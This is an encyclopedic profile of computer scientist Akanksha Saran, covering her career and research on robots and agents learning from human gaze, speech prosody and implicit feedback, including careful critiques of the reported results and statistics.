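# Akanksha Saran: Career and Research on Learning from Human Signals

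## Career, collaborators and stated aims

Akanksha Saran is a computer scientist who studies how robots and software agents can learn from people. Her papers include both observations of where teachers look while showing a robot a task and proofs about what an agent can learn from video. Most of them concern how a machine can work out what a person wants from signals the person gives off anyway. Saran took her doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and then worked at Microsoft Research in New York and at Sony AI.

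Suppose someone wants a kitchen robot to make tea. The robot needs a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as pouring when the kettle has boiled and the cup holds a teabag. One way to learn a policy is *reinforcement learning*, in which the robot tries things and shifts towards whatever scores well under a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes. The reward function might give ten points for a full cup on the table and minus five for a spill. Learning this way can take many failed attempts, and it works only as well as the reward function, which in this example would give cold tea the full ten points.

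*Imitation learning* does not use the scores. The person makes tea a few times, and the robot learns a policy from the demonstrations. A demonstration shows what the person did but not why. If the person moved the sugar bowl, the demonstration doesn't show whether that was part of making tea or the bowl was in the way.

Meanwhile, the person provides a lot of information that neither method uses. They look at the cup before reaching for it, and they say "no" more sharply when the robot tips the kettle towards the cat than when it picks the wrong mug. The word "no" is explicit feedback, while the glance and the sharp tone are *implicit feedback*, which is information about what someone wants that they give without stating it. Giving it takes no extra effort, but it can be hard to interpret. A look at the sugar bowl may mean that the bowl matters or that the person's mind has wandered. Much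 of Saran's research deals with this difficulty.

### Education and early papers

Saran took a B.Tech. in computer science and engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur. Her summer work in those years was on computer hardware. According to Stackforce's *Akanksha Saran*, a third-party career profile, she spent the summer of 2011 at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi working on memory models for hardware accelerators, and the summer of 2012 at EPFL in Lausanne working on the design of chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

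Saran turned to research involving people at Carnegie Mellon University, where she took a master's degree in robotics. In the first half of 2015 she worked there on a camera-based stroke rehabilitation system for the home. The same year she, Damien Teney and Kris Kitani published *Hand Parsing for Fine-Grained Recognition of Human Grasps in Monocular Images*. Researchers studying how people hold things had mostly labelled each grasp in video by hand. Their method automatically identified grasps that are hard to tell apart because they differ only in small details of finger position, using a single ordinary image.

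Their program divided the hand, pixel by pixel, into finger and palm regions, using cues such as finger texture and hand shape, rather than fitting a geometric model of a hand to the picture. It computed features of the grasp from that map, and a classifier learned from labelled examples which features belong to which grasp. To train and test it, they recorded a dataset with a wearable camera and manually traced the hands and their parts. Their method was more than 30 percentage points more accurate than an existing state-of-the-art technique. Like Saran's later work, the study used what a person's body does while the person is busy with something else, but nobody was teaching a machine a task and no agent learned a policy.

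Saran began a doctorate in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin in autumn 2015. Scott Niekum, a roboticist who works on learning from demonstration, had joined the faculty that August after two years as a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon, so Saran was among Niekum's first doctoral students. According to Niekum's curriculum vitae, Niekum and Andrea Thomaz jointly advised Saran from autumn 2015 to autumn 2021, and Saran's thesis is titled *Leveraging Multimodal Human Cues to Enhance Robot Learning from Demonstration*. "Multimodal" cues come through more than one channel, such as sight and sound.

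Yuchen Cui, who started and finished under Niekum in the same terms as Saran, wrote a thesis on a related theme, low-effort ways for people to teach robots. Niekum also held a $450,000 award from the US Air Force's research office from 2020 to 2022 for robot learning from demonstration with "auxiliary contextual data", a term that fits gaze and speech.

Saran's early work includes *Viewpoint Selection for Visual Failure Detection*, a 2017 paper with Niekum, Branka Lakic, Srinjoy Majumdar and Juergen Hess about a robot checking its own work. From many angles, a camera cannot tell whether the tip of a screw is in a hole or beside it. Saran and her coauthors compared three methods for choosing the most revealing view from a fixed set. One searches for small, highly informative visual details, another uses features from a pretrained neural network, and a hybrid uses both in two stages. They tested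 the methods on IKEA furniture assembly and on surveillance by a small drone.

From 2018, Saran's research was mostly about people. Elaine Schaertl Short worked with Saran, Thomaz and Niekum on a system that lets a robot follow a person's gaze, and then on a study of teachers' gaze during demonstrations. Short and Ruohan Zhang also worked with Saran and Niekum on training game-playing agents using gaze data. Saran and Kush Desai are listed as equal contributors to the 2022 study of how teachers speak to a robot. According to Stackforce, Saran spent two summers of the doctorate in industry, at Apple's Interactive Media Group in 2016 and at NVIDIA in Seattle in 2018, where Saran worked on imitation learning and 3D pose estimation.

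### Microsoft, Sony AI and the present post

After her time in Austin, Saran became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. She belonged to the machine learning and reinforcement learning groups, according to AIhub's *Akanksha Saran*, a short biography from that period. Stackforce dates the post from December 2021 to December 2023 and describes a role that ranged from theory to recommender systems and accessibility.

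John Langford is Saran's most frequent co-author from these years. They worked with Paul Mineiro, Tengyang Xie and others on interaction-grounded learning, in which an agent must maximise a reward it never sees by learning to interpret feedback. She and Mineiro also co-wrote a paper applying this approach to recommender systems. With Langford, Jordan Ash and two colleagues, she developed a method for choosing which items in a stream of incoming data a person should label. She worked with Dipendra Misra, Xie, Alex Lamb and Langford on a theoretical study of what agents can learn from unlabelled video. She and Langford also co-wrote a paper on typing by eye movement, which appeared in 2025, after she had left for Sony AI.

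Author order is a poor guide to who did what. Xie and Saran declared equal contributions to their 2022 paper, as did Misra and Saran for the 2024 video study. The recommender paper lists its six authors alphabetically, so Saran's fifth place doesn't indicate how much she contributed. She is first author on the labelling method paper. Outsiders can't tell from these notes who proved which theorem, and it would be as wrong to credit the theory to Saran alone as to treat her as a junior contributor. She also kept up her Austin connection, working with Wonjoon Goo and Niekum on a 2023 imitation learning paper led by Harshit Sikchi, a later student of Niekum's.

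Saran joined the reinforcement learning group at Sony AI in December 2023. Stackforce describes the job as training interactive agents for PlayStation games. While there, she returned to a subject from Austin, the human voice, with Kim Baraka, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024) studied whether the way a teacher says something, as opposed to the words, can help an agent learn. Matilda Knierim in Amsterdam and Sahil Jain at Sony AI share first authorship, Desai is again a co-author, and Saran and Baraka are listed last as equal advisers. This was a change of role for Saran, who was the student first author on most of the Austin papers.

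Saran has probably worked at Adobe in Bengaluru since May 2026, but the only source for this is a Stackforce profile, which gives her title as Research Scientist II. In February 2026 she still described herself as a research scientist at Sony AI, which is consistent with a move three months later. Neither she nor Adobe appears to have announced the move. The profile's Microsoft and Sony AI entries agree with other records, but it contains at least one clear error, a doctorate that runs from January 2021 to the present.

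### Stated aims

Saran describes a core goal of her research as lowering the barriers that keep end users from benefiting from systems that learn through interaction. She wants these systems to be robust and sample-efficient, meaning that they learn from few examples. She is also especially interested in algorithms with provable guarantees. Such guarantees are hard to reconcile with her goal of access because they require assumptions about how a person's signals arise, and people using a system at home may not behave as assumed.

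An earlier statement of purpose is *Human Gaze Assisted Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a survey that Zhang led and Saran co-wrote with Niekum, Dana Ballard, Mary Hayhoe and three others. They start from the idea that gaze reveals much about what is going on in someone's mind. Gaze research had grown quickly in computer vision, language processing, decision learning and robotics, and they wrote partly to improve communication between those fields. The survey covers how researchers collect gaze data, how they model where people look, and what they use gaze for. They proposed "human-centered" artificial intelligence as a common goal.

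The fullest research agenda with Saran as an author is *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025), which grew from three workshops at an academic conference on human-robot interaction. Three of its nineteen authors coordinated the work, and Saran is one of eight who led sections or contributed significantly.

Their complaint is about a division of labour in which people supply demonstrations, preferably in enormous quantities, and robots then learn in isolation. They want the learning to happen during the interaction, and they define the field by four conditions:

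- At least one robot interacts with at least one person.
- The robot gets better at a task because of that interaction.
- The person acts or communicates in ways that influence the robot's behaviour.
- The robot acts or communicates in ways that influence the person's input.

A robot that uses a program to recognise sentiment in conversation qualifies if it trains that program from people's responses to its actions while interacting with them, but not if it only runs a ready-made one.

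By this definition, a good part of Saran's own work falls outside the field. When she, Zhang, Short and Niekum trained agents on Atari games with gaze data, the people had finished playing before any agent began to learn, and there was no robot. Baraka and colleagues acknowledge that much research on learning from demonstration is one-way in this sense. The term has had some use since. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), which is about modelling the decisions people make as they teach robots, has it in the subtitle and cites the 2025 paper.

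Baraka and colleagues sort the open problems into four themes. Under the human theme, they ask how people actually teach robots and whom a robot should ask when several people are available. The robot-learning theme includes inconsistent teaching and unsafe behaviour. Under interaction, they discuss the ideas that a person and a robot form of each other's abilities, and how easily both can be wrong. The broader context theme includes accountability, such as whether the driver, the manufacturer or the algorithm's designer is at fault when a car learns a dangerous habit from its driver.

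The authors present implicit feedback chiefly as a way to reduce the cost of human data. They describe such signals as available "for free", and four of the seven works they cite on that point are Saran's. In one application they imagine, a driver tends to look at a pedestrian before braking, and the car learns over time to prepare for a stop when the driver's eyes move, before the driver brakes. They also note that somebody has to supply the eye tracker or microphone. This matters a good deal for Saran's aim of access, because a signal that takes no effort from the teacher may still need equipment the teacher does not own.

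The agenda ends with four recommendations for researchers. They should stop treating people as oracles who are always available and never wrong, and do more with less data, computation and human effort. They should also let people and robots switch between the roles of teacher and learner, and take the risks seriously.

Baraka and colleagues argue for doing more with less partly because robots gather data slowly. Large language models train on trillions of samples, and one robot recording thirty frames a second would need over a thousand years to gather a single trillion. This is not much of an obstacle by itself, since a thousand robots would need about a year, and Baraka and colleagues grant that a large enough population of robots might gather enough data. They reply that the first robots in homes will have to learn before such a dataset exists. They also argue that people contradict themselves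 and one another, and that the hidden human labour that cleans up such data cannot keep pace with a robot that learns in real time. These two points seem stronger because adding robots would not solve either problem.

They begin their discussion of risk with Tay, the 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was producing hateful language within 16 hours. A robot that anyone can teach is open to the same misuse, and it can also act physically. They propose that systems continuously assess what users teach them against established ethical frameworks, but they do not explain how a robot would tell a malicious lesson from an eccentric one. Nineteen people made that recommendation jointly. No statement by Saran alone on AI alignment, risk or governance has come to light, and her public record consists of research.

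## Studies of people: gaze and speech as teaching signals

### Where teachers look

Before a robot can learn from a person's gaze, it has to work out what the person is looking at. Eye-tracking glasses can measure this, but in *Human Gaze Following for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), Saran, Majumdar and colleagues tried using a camera on the robot's head instead. An existing neural network used the image of a person's face to produce a coarse heat map of where in the picture the person was probably looking. For each object it recognised, their system added up the heat map's values inside the object's outline and divided the total by the object's area. It then chose the object with the highest result.

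Ten people tested the system by staring at four household objects for five seconds at a time. The system scored 0.53 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections, when the people were seated and the objects were in a row. The better of two existing methods scored 0.37. The new system beat both in three of five arrangements (the paper's text has four, but its table has three) and did slightly worse when the objects were scattered or stacked. Even at its best, the system made frequent mistakes, and these people had been told to hold their gaze, whereas someone making tea may look at each object for a fraction of a second.

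In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Short and colleagues (2019) used eye-tracking glasses to study where people look while teaching a robot. Twenty people, half of whom had worked with a robot arm before, taught each task in two ways. In *kinesthetic teaching* they moved the robot's arm through the task by hand, and in a *video demonstration* they did the task themselves in front of the robot's camera.

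In one task, people poured pasta from two cups into two bowls. In the other, which was deliberately ambiguous, they placed a ladle on a table. The researchers sometimes told each person to put the ladle to the right of a yellow bowl and sometimes to the left of a red plate. The bowl and the plate were side by side, so both instructions led to the same spot. After discarding poor recordings, Saran and colleagues had data from 16 people for each task.

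In both video and kinesthetic demonstrations, people looked mostly at objects that mattered to the task. In the pouring videos, their gaze during a step such as reaching or grasping matched that step's target at least 70% of the time for novices and 75% for experts. The kinesthetic recordings had twelve times as many gaze switches between objects, but they were also more than four times as long. Saran and colleagues also report that novices watched the robot's gripper more than experts did, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The p-value was 0.81 for pouring and 0.18 for placement, and researchers usually want one below 0.05.

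In the ladle task, people looked longer at whichever object the instruction mentioned, the plate or the bowl, although the ladle ended up in the same place. A robot that recorded only the ladle's final position could not have distinguished the two instructions. The difference in gaze was significant in the video demonstrations and for novices moving the arm, but not for experts moving it.

### What "up to" hides

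Saran and colleagues then tested whether gaze would help a machine learn. They started with subtask classification, labelling each frame of first-person video with the step under way. They trained two neural networks with and without gaze coordinates as an extra input, and reported a gain of "up to 6%" in the abstract. That figure comes from one network on the video demonstrations, where accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.9%. The other three gains were 0.7, 0.8 and 1.1 percentage points. The other network reached 87.0% on the same videos without gaze, so gaze raised the best accuracy on those videos by about two points.

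They also tried gaze in *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers the reward function that a demonstrator seems to pursue and then trains a policy on it. In the Bayesian version, the program considers many possible reward functions R and weighs each against the demonstrations D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

P(D | R) is large when the demonstrator's actions would score well under R. For the ladle, each R was a set of weights on positions around the objects. A ladle between the bowl and the plate fits "right of the bowl" and "left of the plate" equally well, so P(D | R) doesn't distinguish between them. Saran and colleagues used gaze to adjust P(R), the weight a reward function has before the program considers the actions. They lowered P(R) for any reward function that ranked two objects in a different order from how long the person had looked at each.

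They measured success by *policy loss*, which is how much less reward the learned policy earns than the best policy for the true instruction, over 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. With five video demonstrations, gaze cut the loss by 93% for the bowl (from 0.678 to 0.046) and by 42% for the plate (from 0.036 to 0.021). The "up to 67%" in the abstract is the average of these two reductions. The averages for the other three conditions were between 53% and 58%, so the 67% figure is more representative than the headline figure for subtask classification.

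Without gaze, the loss in each condition was much higher for one object than for the other, and which object had the higher loss varied. The bowl had the lower loss with one kinesthetic demonstration (0.073) but the higher loss with five (0.619). One would expect this from a program guessing between the two objects, and gaze mostly corrected the wrong guesses. So gaze helps a great deal when the demonstrated action is uninformative by design, but the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where the action is more informative. Ethics rules prevent Saran and colleagues from releasing the participants' data, so outsiders can run the published code only on dummy data.

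### How teachers talk to a robot

In *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots* (2022), Saran, Desai and colleagues recorded twenty students teaching a Sawyer robot arm. They analysed data from eighteen, because network problems spoiled two recordings. The students demonstrated opening a box to take out a wooden object and cutting up a wooden banana held together with Velcro, again both kinesthetically (by moving the robot's arm) and by video. The researchers asked half the students to narrate and told the other half only that the robot could watch and listen.

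Saran and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in the teachers' speech by turning each word into numbers that represent its meaning and calculating how widely the numbers spread. The variety did not differ significantly between conditions. They conclude that teachers convey similar concepts throughout, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. A study of eighteen people can easily miss a real difference, and two teachers could use quite different words whose numbers spread equally widely.

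Narrators did talk more, speaking for 76% of a demonstration on average compared with 37% for the others, although Saran and colleagues had predicted similar amounts. The standard deviation in the second group was 40 percentage points, so some of its members must have said very little while others talked most of the time. This weakens the case for speech as a signal that takes no extra effort from the teacher. A robot that relies on unprompted speech may get almost none, and having to narrate takes effort.

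People also talked less while moving the robot's arm (49% of the time) than while doing the task themselves (65%), probably because the arm needed their attention. Saran and colleagues write that eight of ten measures of prosody, or how people spoke rather than what they said, were significantly higher in kinesthetic teaching. Their table shows significant differences for all eight, but average energy, average loudness and speaking rate were lower, not higher. Teachers moving the arm were quieter on average but had louder peaks, which would be consistent with long periods of concentration and occasional outbursts.

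Teachers who narrated while moving the arm spoke less during errors than at other times (57% against 70%), and more quietly on average, although Saran and colleagues had expected more emphatic speech during errors. They sounded frustrated during 15% of the time they spent on errors and 1% of the rest, but with nine people in the group, this difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Teachers who had not been told to narrate showed no frustration.

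A classifier nevertheless detected errors in the narrators' kinesthetic demonstrations with F1 scores of 0.89 for the box and 0.82 for the banana, against less than 0.5 for guessing. Most of that success depended on features that human annotators supplied, including emotion labels such as "surprise", which they assigned while marking the errors in the same recordings. With only computer-calculated prosody measures, the scores were 0.56 and 0.55. The voice does seem to carry information about errors, but a robot working alone in 2022 could have extracted little of it this way.

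### Teaching with "yes" and "no"

Knierim and colleagues limited their teachers to the words "yes" and "no" so that differences in wording could not obscure the effect of pitch, loudness or rhythm.

To design an agent that responds to tone, Knierim and colleagues first needed to know how people talk to such an agent, but they didn't have one. They couldn't use an agent that ignored the teacher instead, because in early pilots teachers became less expressive when the agent followed a fixed path. So the researchers had a hidden person play the agent, an arrangement known as a Wizard of Oz study.

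They recruited 28 people and split them into 14 pairs, each with a teacher and a "wizard" who controlled the robot. The teacher watched the robot on a grid, where it had to pick up a nut and take it to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. The wizard saw the same grid with everything but the robot removed, heard the teacher's voice and steered with the arrow keys. Each move took 1.25 seconds, and when the wizard pressed nothing for a while, the robot moved at random. The teachers thought a computer was listening, and were told to speak as they would to a two-year-old because the computer was sensitive to how they said the words. Their tone was therefore partly a performance, so it is less clear that people would give this signal without being asked.

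Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" significantly more loudly than "yes". The same number said it with more energy, but energy and loudness were two ways of averaging the same sound wave, so the two results are effectively one finding. Seven said the two words at different pitches.

A loud "no" is useful to a learner only if its loudness adds something to the word, for example if a teacher is loudest about the worst mistakes. To check this, Knierim and colleagues compared the voice with the *advantage* of each move:

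A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after making move a in situation s and then playing perfectly, and V(s) is the expected total reward from playing perfectly starting in s. The advantage is zero for the best move and negative for any other. They counted the loudness of a "yes" as positive and of a "no" as negative, then correlated this signed loudness with the advantage.

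The correlation was significant for only three of the 14 teachers, and it was weak, with a magnitude of at most 0.25. One of the three showed the reverse pattern, giving emphatic praise for poor moves and emphatic criticism of good ones. The correlation across the whole group was not significant (p = 0.23). Pitch correlated with the advantage for one teacher, while the length and repetition of words did not correlate with it for any.

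Even the positive correlations may not reflect tone, because the sign came from the word. A teacher who said "yes" to good moves and "no" to bad ones at a constant volume would also have produced a positive correlation, so it is odd that so few teachers showed one. Timing may be part of the reason, since a teacher who takes a second to react is commenting on a move that has already ended.

A fixed rule that louder speech is more important would help an agent learning from two of these teachers, mislead one learning from the third, and make little difference with the other eleven. Knierim and colleagues suggest calibrating the agent to each teacher. They also found that people whose jobs involved more teaching got the robot to the goal in fewer steps (r = −0.68, p = 0.02), although the number of steps also depended on how well the wizard understood them.

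### Two tests with learning algorithms

Despite the weak correlations, Knierim and colleagues tried adding prosody to two existing algorithms. The first, TAMER, learns to predict how a person would rate each action and then chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. They replayed the only four of the 14 sessions with complete logs to two versions of TAMER. The standard version received only the teacher's words, while the other also received the teacher's pitch, loudness and energy, combined into one number and adjusted for that person's normal voice. They counted how often each version's policy chose an optimal move.

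Prosody significantly improved results for three of the four teachers. The average over all four was also higher, but not significantly. Both versions had the same words, so this comparison isolates tone. But the test was small and used old recordings, so the agent never made its own moves and no teacher could react to what it had learned.

The other test used T-REX, which infers a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. One person played three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no". Knierim and colleagues added a *contrastive audio loss*, a penalty that applies while T-REX is learning its reward function. It draws together the predicted rewards of two snippets of play that came with the same word, compared with snippets that came with different words. For snippets m and n, with predicted total rewards R and voice pitches p, the main quantities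 are:

similarity = 1 / (1 + |R_m − R_n|)

temperature = t₀ + |p_m − p_n|

The loss divides similarity by temperature, where t₀ is a small constant. Two snippets with nearly the same pitch have a low temperature, so the loss pushes the algorithm more strongly to give them similar rewards. The idea came from the player's voice, which tended to rise in pitch with the size of the gain when the player said "yes" and with the size of the loss when the player said "no".

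| Game | Correlation of pitch with reward, "yes" | Correlation of pitch with reward, "no" | T-REX score | T-REX score with audio loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.13 | −0.12 | 414 | 663 |
| Seaquest | 0.20 | −0.77 | 679 | 704 |
| Space Invaders | 0.37 | −0.38 | 1235 | 1781 |

The scores rose in all three games, by 60%, 4% and 44%. Knierim and colleagues conclude that both the words and the tone helped, but their experiment can't show that. Plain T-REX received no audio, so the words alone may account for the whole gain. A third version with the words but without the pitch would have shown whether the tone added anything. The table gives some reason to suspect that the words explain the gain. Ms. Pac-Man had the largest percentage increase, yet it was the only game where pitch had no significant link with reward. The score barely rose in Seaquest, where that link was strongest.

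The scores may also overstate how well the method works. Knierim and colleagues trained with three random seeds, which set the chance elements of a training run, and reported only the best result. The study had only one player, so it is also impossible to know whether the method would work for someone with a different voice or different habits.

Kate Candon, a doctoral student at Yale, came to doubt that implicit feedback is enough by itself. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes recording people's faces while they played a version of Space Invaders with an agent. Their reactions predicted fairly well which behaviour they preferred in the agent, though some of the strongest reactions had nothing to do with the agent. One player looked confused and upset, which seemed a clear sign of disapproval, but she had just lost her first life. People also differ in what their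 expressions mean. Candon now combines implicit feedback, which was "just so hard" to use alone, with explicit feedback from buttons marked "good job" and "bad job".

The prosody studies already combine the two, since every change of tone accompanies a "yes" or a "no". This removes some of the ambiguity that Candon encountered, but the problem of context remains, because the Atari player sometimes reacted to what had just happened and sometimes anticipated what was coming. Knierim and colleagues therefore included half a second of play before and after each word.

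### EyeO: correcting an eye tracker while someone types

Context is much easier to establish in gaze typing, where a person types by looking at keys on a screen. People who cannot use their hands or voice rely on it, including many with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. The system has to know exactly where they are looking, but eye trackers lose accuracy as people move or the light changes. To correct this, users usually have to stop typing and follow a series of dots around the screen with their eyes.

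*EyeO* (Saran, Alber and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to correct the drift without interrupting the user. The paper appeared in 2025 in the extended abstracts of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Drift is hard to detect because people adapt to it. If the tracker reads too far to the right, they learn to look to the left of the key they want, and the system registers the correct key despite the error. But when they look up to read what they have typed, they have no reason to compensate, so they look straight at the text.

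When the gaze rests for more than 100 milliseconds above the keyboard and within 150 pixels of the last typed letter, EyeO treats that letter as the one the person is reading. It takes the distance between the letter and the measured gaze as the tracker's error. It averages this error over a sliding window of 64 readings, limits the result to 200 pixels in each direction and adds it as a correction when the person goes back to typing.

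Saran and colleagues recruited twenty people from their own organisations. One found gaze typing too uncomfortable and withdrew, so the results cover nineteen. Each typed five phrases with EyeO and five with an ordinary system. The researchers shifted the tracker by 75 pixels left, right, up or down for four of the phrases and did not shift it for the fifth.

People typed 22.7 characters a minute with EyeO and 20.3 without it, a significant but modest gain. They gave up on an average of 0.05 phrases each with EyeO and 0.6 without it, which was also a significant difference. They used the backspace key less with EyeO, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Fourteen people preferred EyeO, three preferred the ordinary system, and two had no preference. Saran and colleagues also report a speed of 25.9 for EyeO, counting only the typing after each person's first look at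 the text. They compare it with the ordinary system's speed over whole phrases, so the two speeds are measured differently.

EyeO's correction depends on people reading the text, so it failed for one participant who hardly looked at the text and watched for the keys to turn red instead. Some participants found the ordinary system's constant error easier to live with than one that kept changing, though nobody had told them that reading triggered the correction. The test also used an artificial error that was the same across the whole screen, whereas real errors can vary from one part to another.

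None of the nineteen relied on gaze typing in daily life. Saran and colleagues instead demonstrated EyeO to a group that included caregivers, staff of ALS organisations and a woman with cerebral palsy who types by gaze. The group said that people with ALS may recalibrate as often as 50 times a day, and they were keen to try the system. They also warned that some medicines dry the eyes or change the pupils, which recalibration can't fix. One member worried that automatic correction would make experienced users miss, because they already compensate well out of habit. The group recommended a switch to turn the correction off.

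## Benchmark experiments: imitation and choosing what to label

### A penalty for missing what the player looked at

In the robot study, gaze helped most with one task that was ambiguous by design. To test it more widely, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, used twenty Atari games. A public dataset, Atari-HEAD, contains recordings of four people playing these games and of where they looked. Saran and colleagues added gaze to three kinds of imitation learning:

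- *Behavioural cloning* trains a network to predict the player's action from the picture on the screen.
- *Behavioural cloning from observation* (BCO) works without a record of the player's actions. The agent first plays by itself to learn which actions cause which changes on the screen, then uses that knowledge to guess what the player did.
- *T-REX*, the method that Knierim and colleagues later combined with a voice signal, infers a reward function from ranked demonstrations.

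All three use convolutional networks, which turn an image into a coarse map of activations. High activation in a cell means roughly that the network is using that part of the picture. The gaze method scales this map so that its cells add up to 1, does the same with a heat map of the player's gaze, and compares the two using the *coverage-based gaze loss*:

CGL = Σ g × log(g / f)

Here g is a cell's share of the gaze, f is its share of the activation, and the sum runs over all cells. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to g and f to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose a screen from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, has only four cells, and the player looks equally at the ball and the paddle:

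| | Ball | Paddle | Bricks | Empty space | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's gaze | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Network that matches the gaze | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network with even activation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Network that misses the ball | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.20 |

Nearly all of the last penalty comes from the ball's cell, which contributes 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.05) = 1.15. The bricks and the empty space add nothing because g is zero there, so Saran and colleagues describe the loss as not penalizing activation where the player did not look. They wanted this because people also use things they remember without looking at them. But the shares of activation must add up to 1, so any activation on the bricks leaves less for the ball. That is why the even network has a penalty of 0.69 although it covers everything the player looked at.

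During training, the network minimises a weighted sum of this loss and its usual imitation loss. The gaze loss uses activations that the network already computes, so the method adds no learnable parameters. After training, the agent needs only the screen, so a teacher would need an eye tracker only while teaching.

### What drives the averages

Saran and colleagues report average gains of 95% for behavioural cloning, 343% for BCO and 390% for T-REX. They tested each method with a small and a large amount of data, and each of these figures is the better of the two results. The two results differ greatly for BCO, whose gain with 15 minutes of play was 161%.

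An average of percentages also depends heavily on games where the original agent scored almost nothing. The last two columns below are calculated from the per-game scores in the paper's longer version (2020).

| Method | Play per game | Reported average gain | Game with the largest gain | Average without that game | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 15 minutes | 95% | Montezuma's Revenge (100 to 1,200 points) | 42% | 47% |
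| BCO | 300 minutes | 343% | Centipede (184 to 8,391 points) | 101% | 11% |
| T-REX | 30 minutes | 390% | Frostbite (1 to 37 points) | 177% | 71% |

More than half of the T-REX average comes from a rise of 36 points in Frostbite, where plain behavioural cloning scored over 1,600. But the averages leave out games in which the original agent scored zero and the new one did not, and some of those gains were substantial, such as T-REX's rise from 0 to 2,660 points in Road Runner. The result for behavioural cloning is the most convincing of the three, because gaze raised the score in 19 of 20 games with 15 minutes of play and in all 20 with 300 minutes.

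The BCO result is much weaker. Saran and colleagues replaced the gaze map with a map of what was moving on the screen, and report that gaze helped more (an average gain of 343% against 213% with 300 minutes of play). The whole difference comes from Centipede. Over the other sixteen games counted in both averages, each map gave a gain of 108%. In five games where gaze improved BCO, the motion map produced an identical score, sometimes with no variation over thirty episodes. Those agents may have been repeating one action, in which case the gains have little to do with gaze.

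Saran and colleagues also compared the gaze loss with AGIL, an earlier method that adds a second pathway to the network. This pathway receives the picture with everything dimmed except where a person would probably look, so AGIL needs predicted gaze even during play. With 15 minutes of data, the gaze loss improved on behavioural cloning by 95% on average and AGIL by 10%, and the gaze loss scored higher than AGIL in 15 of 20 games. With 300 minutes, the average improvements were 86% for the gaze loss and 52% for AGIL. When they gave AGIL's second pathway the ordinary picture, it still improved on behavioural cloning by 28%, so about half of AGIL's advantage with 300 minutes of data could come from having a larger network.

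### Causal confusion and a later competitor

In *causal confusion*, an imitator predicts a demonstrator's actions well but for the wrong reason. If a car's dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, a network may learn to brake when the light is on, and then never start braking on its own. Gaze data might prevent this error, since the driver looks at the road and not at the light.

To induce causal confusion, Saran and colleagues printed the player's previous action on the game screen. Players often repeat an action, so a network can predict most moves by copying the printed one. Behavioural cloning's score fell by 48% on average, and the version with gaze fell by 34%. Much of this difference comes from Enduro, where the score rose from 4 to 8 with gaze and fell from 12 to 3 without it. Excluding Enduro, the average drops were 47% and 41%. The gaze agents lost less in eleven games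 and more in eight, so the evidence that the gaze loss function reduces causal confusion is weak.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, ran a similar test and compared their own method directly with Saran's. GABRIL also steers activation with gaze, but it explicitly pushes activation down where the player did not look, and its gaze map includes where the player looked shortly before and after each frame. These are the average gains over behavioural cloning in fifteen Atari games:

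| Method | Normal games | Games with the previous action on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage-based gaze loss | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| AGIL | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |

Saran's method barely worked here, and AGIL outperformed it. One reason may be that the demonstrations were better, which left less room for gaze data to help. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded new players because behavioural cloning did poorly on Atari-HEAD, which they suspect contains mediocre play. In Seaquest, their plain behavioural cloning scored 506, while Saran's scored 194 with 15 minutes of play and 176 with 300 minutes. Researchers also have an interest in their own method winning, although Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned the competing methods and trained eight networks for each method and game. The large gains of 2021 probably don't carry over to other data, but GABRIL's results suggest that gaze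 can still help. In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved on behavioural cloning by about 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes.

### Imitation as a ranking game

BCO has to guess the demonstrator's actions, and in up to seven of the twenty games it could not learn to do so accurately. Any robot that learns from video has the same problem, because a video of someone opening a door contains no motor commands. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, which appeared in a journal in 2023, treated imitation as a game between two learners. The reward learner looks for a reward function that agrees with a set of rankings, and the policy learner tries to earn as much of that reward as it can. Each round has four steps:

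1. The policy learner acts, and the program records the states it reaches.
2. The program pairs this record with the expert's and ranks the expert's higher.
3. The reward learner adjusts its reward function R to bring R close to 0 in the states of the worse behaviour and close to a chosen number k in those of the better one. It does this by minimising the average of R² over the former plus the average of (R − k)² over the latter.
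4. The policy learner trains on the new reward function.

Several earlier methods fit this description, but they rank only the agent against the expert. An agent that can't see the expert's actions has to find out by trial and error how to reach the expert's states. Until it does, knowing that all its attempts are worse than the expert's doesn't help it choose among them. Ranking imperfect attempts against each other gives it a way to choose, for instance by placing a robot hand that touches the door handle above one that waves in the air. Sikchi and colleagues generate some rankings automatically, by blending the agent's recorded behavior with the expert's and giving a halfway blend a target reward of k/2. They can also add rankings from other sources.

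Sikchi and colleagues proved a limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the expert. The limit gets tighter as the two learners make smaller errors and as k grows. Extra rankings can loosen the limit by narrowing the gap in reward between agent and expert. The researchers expected better guidance to make up for this, and their experiments are consistent with that.

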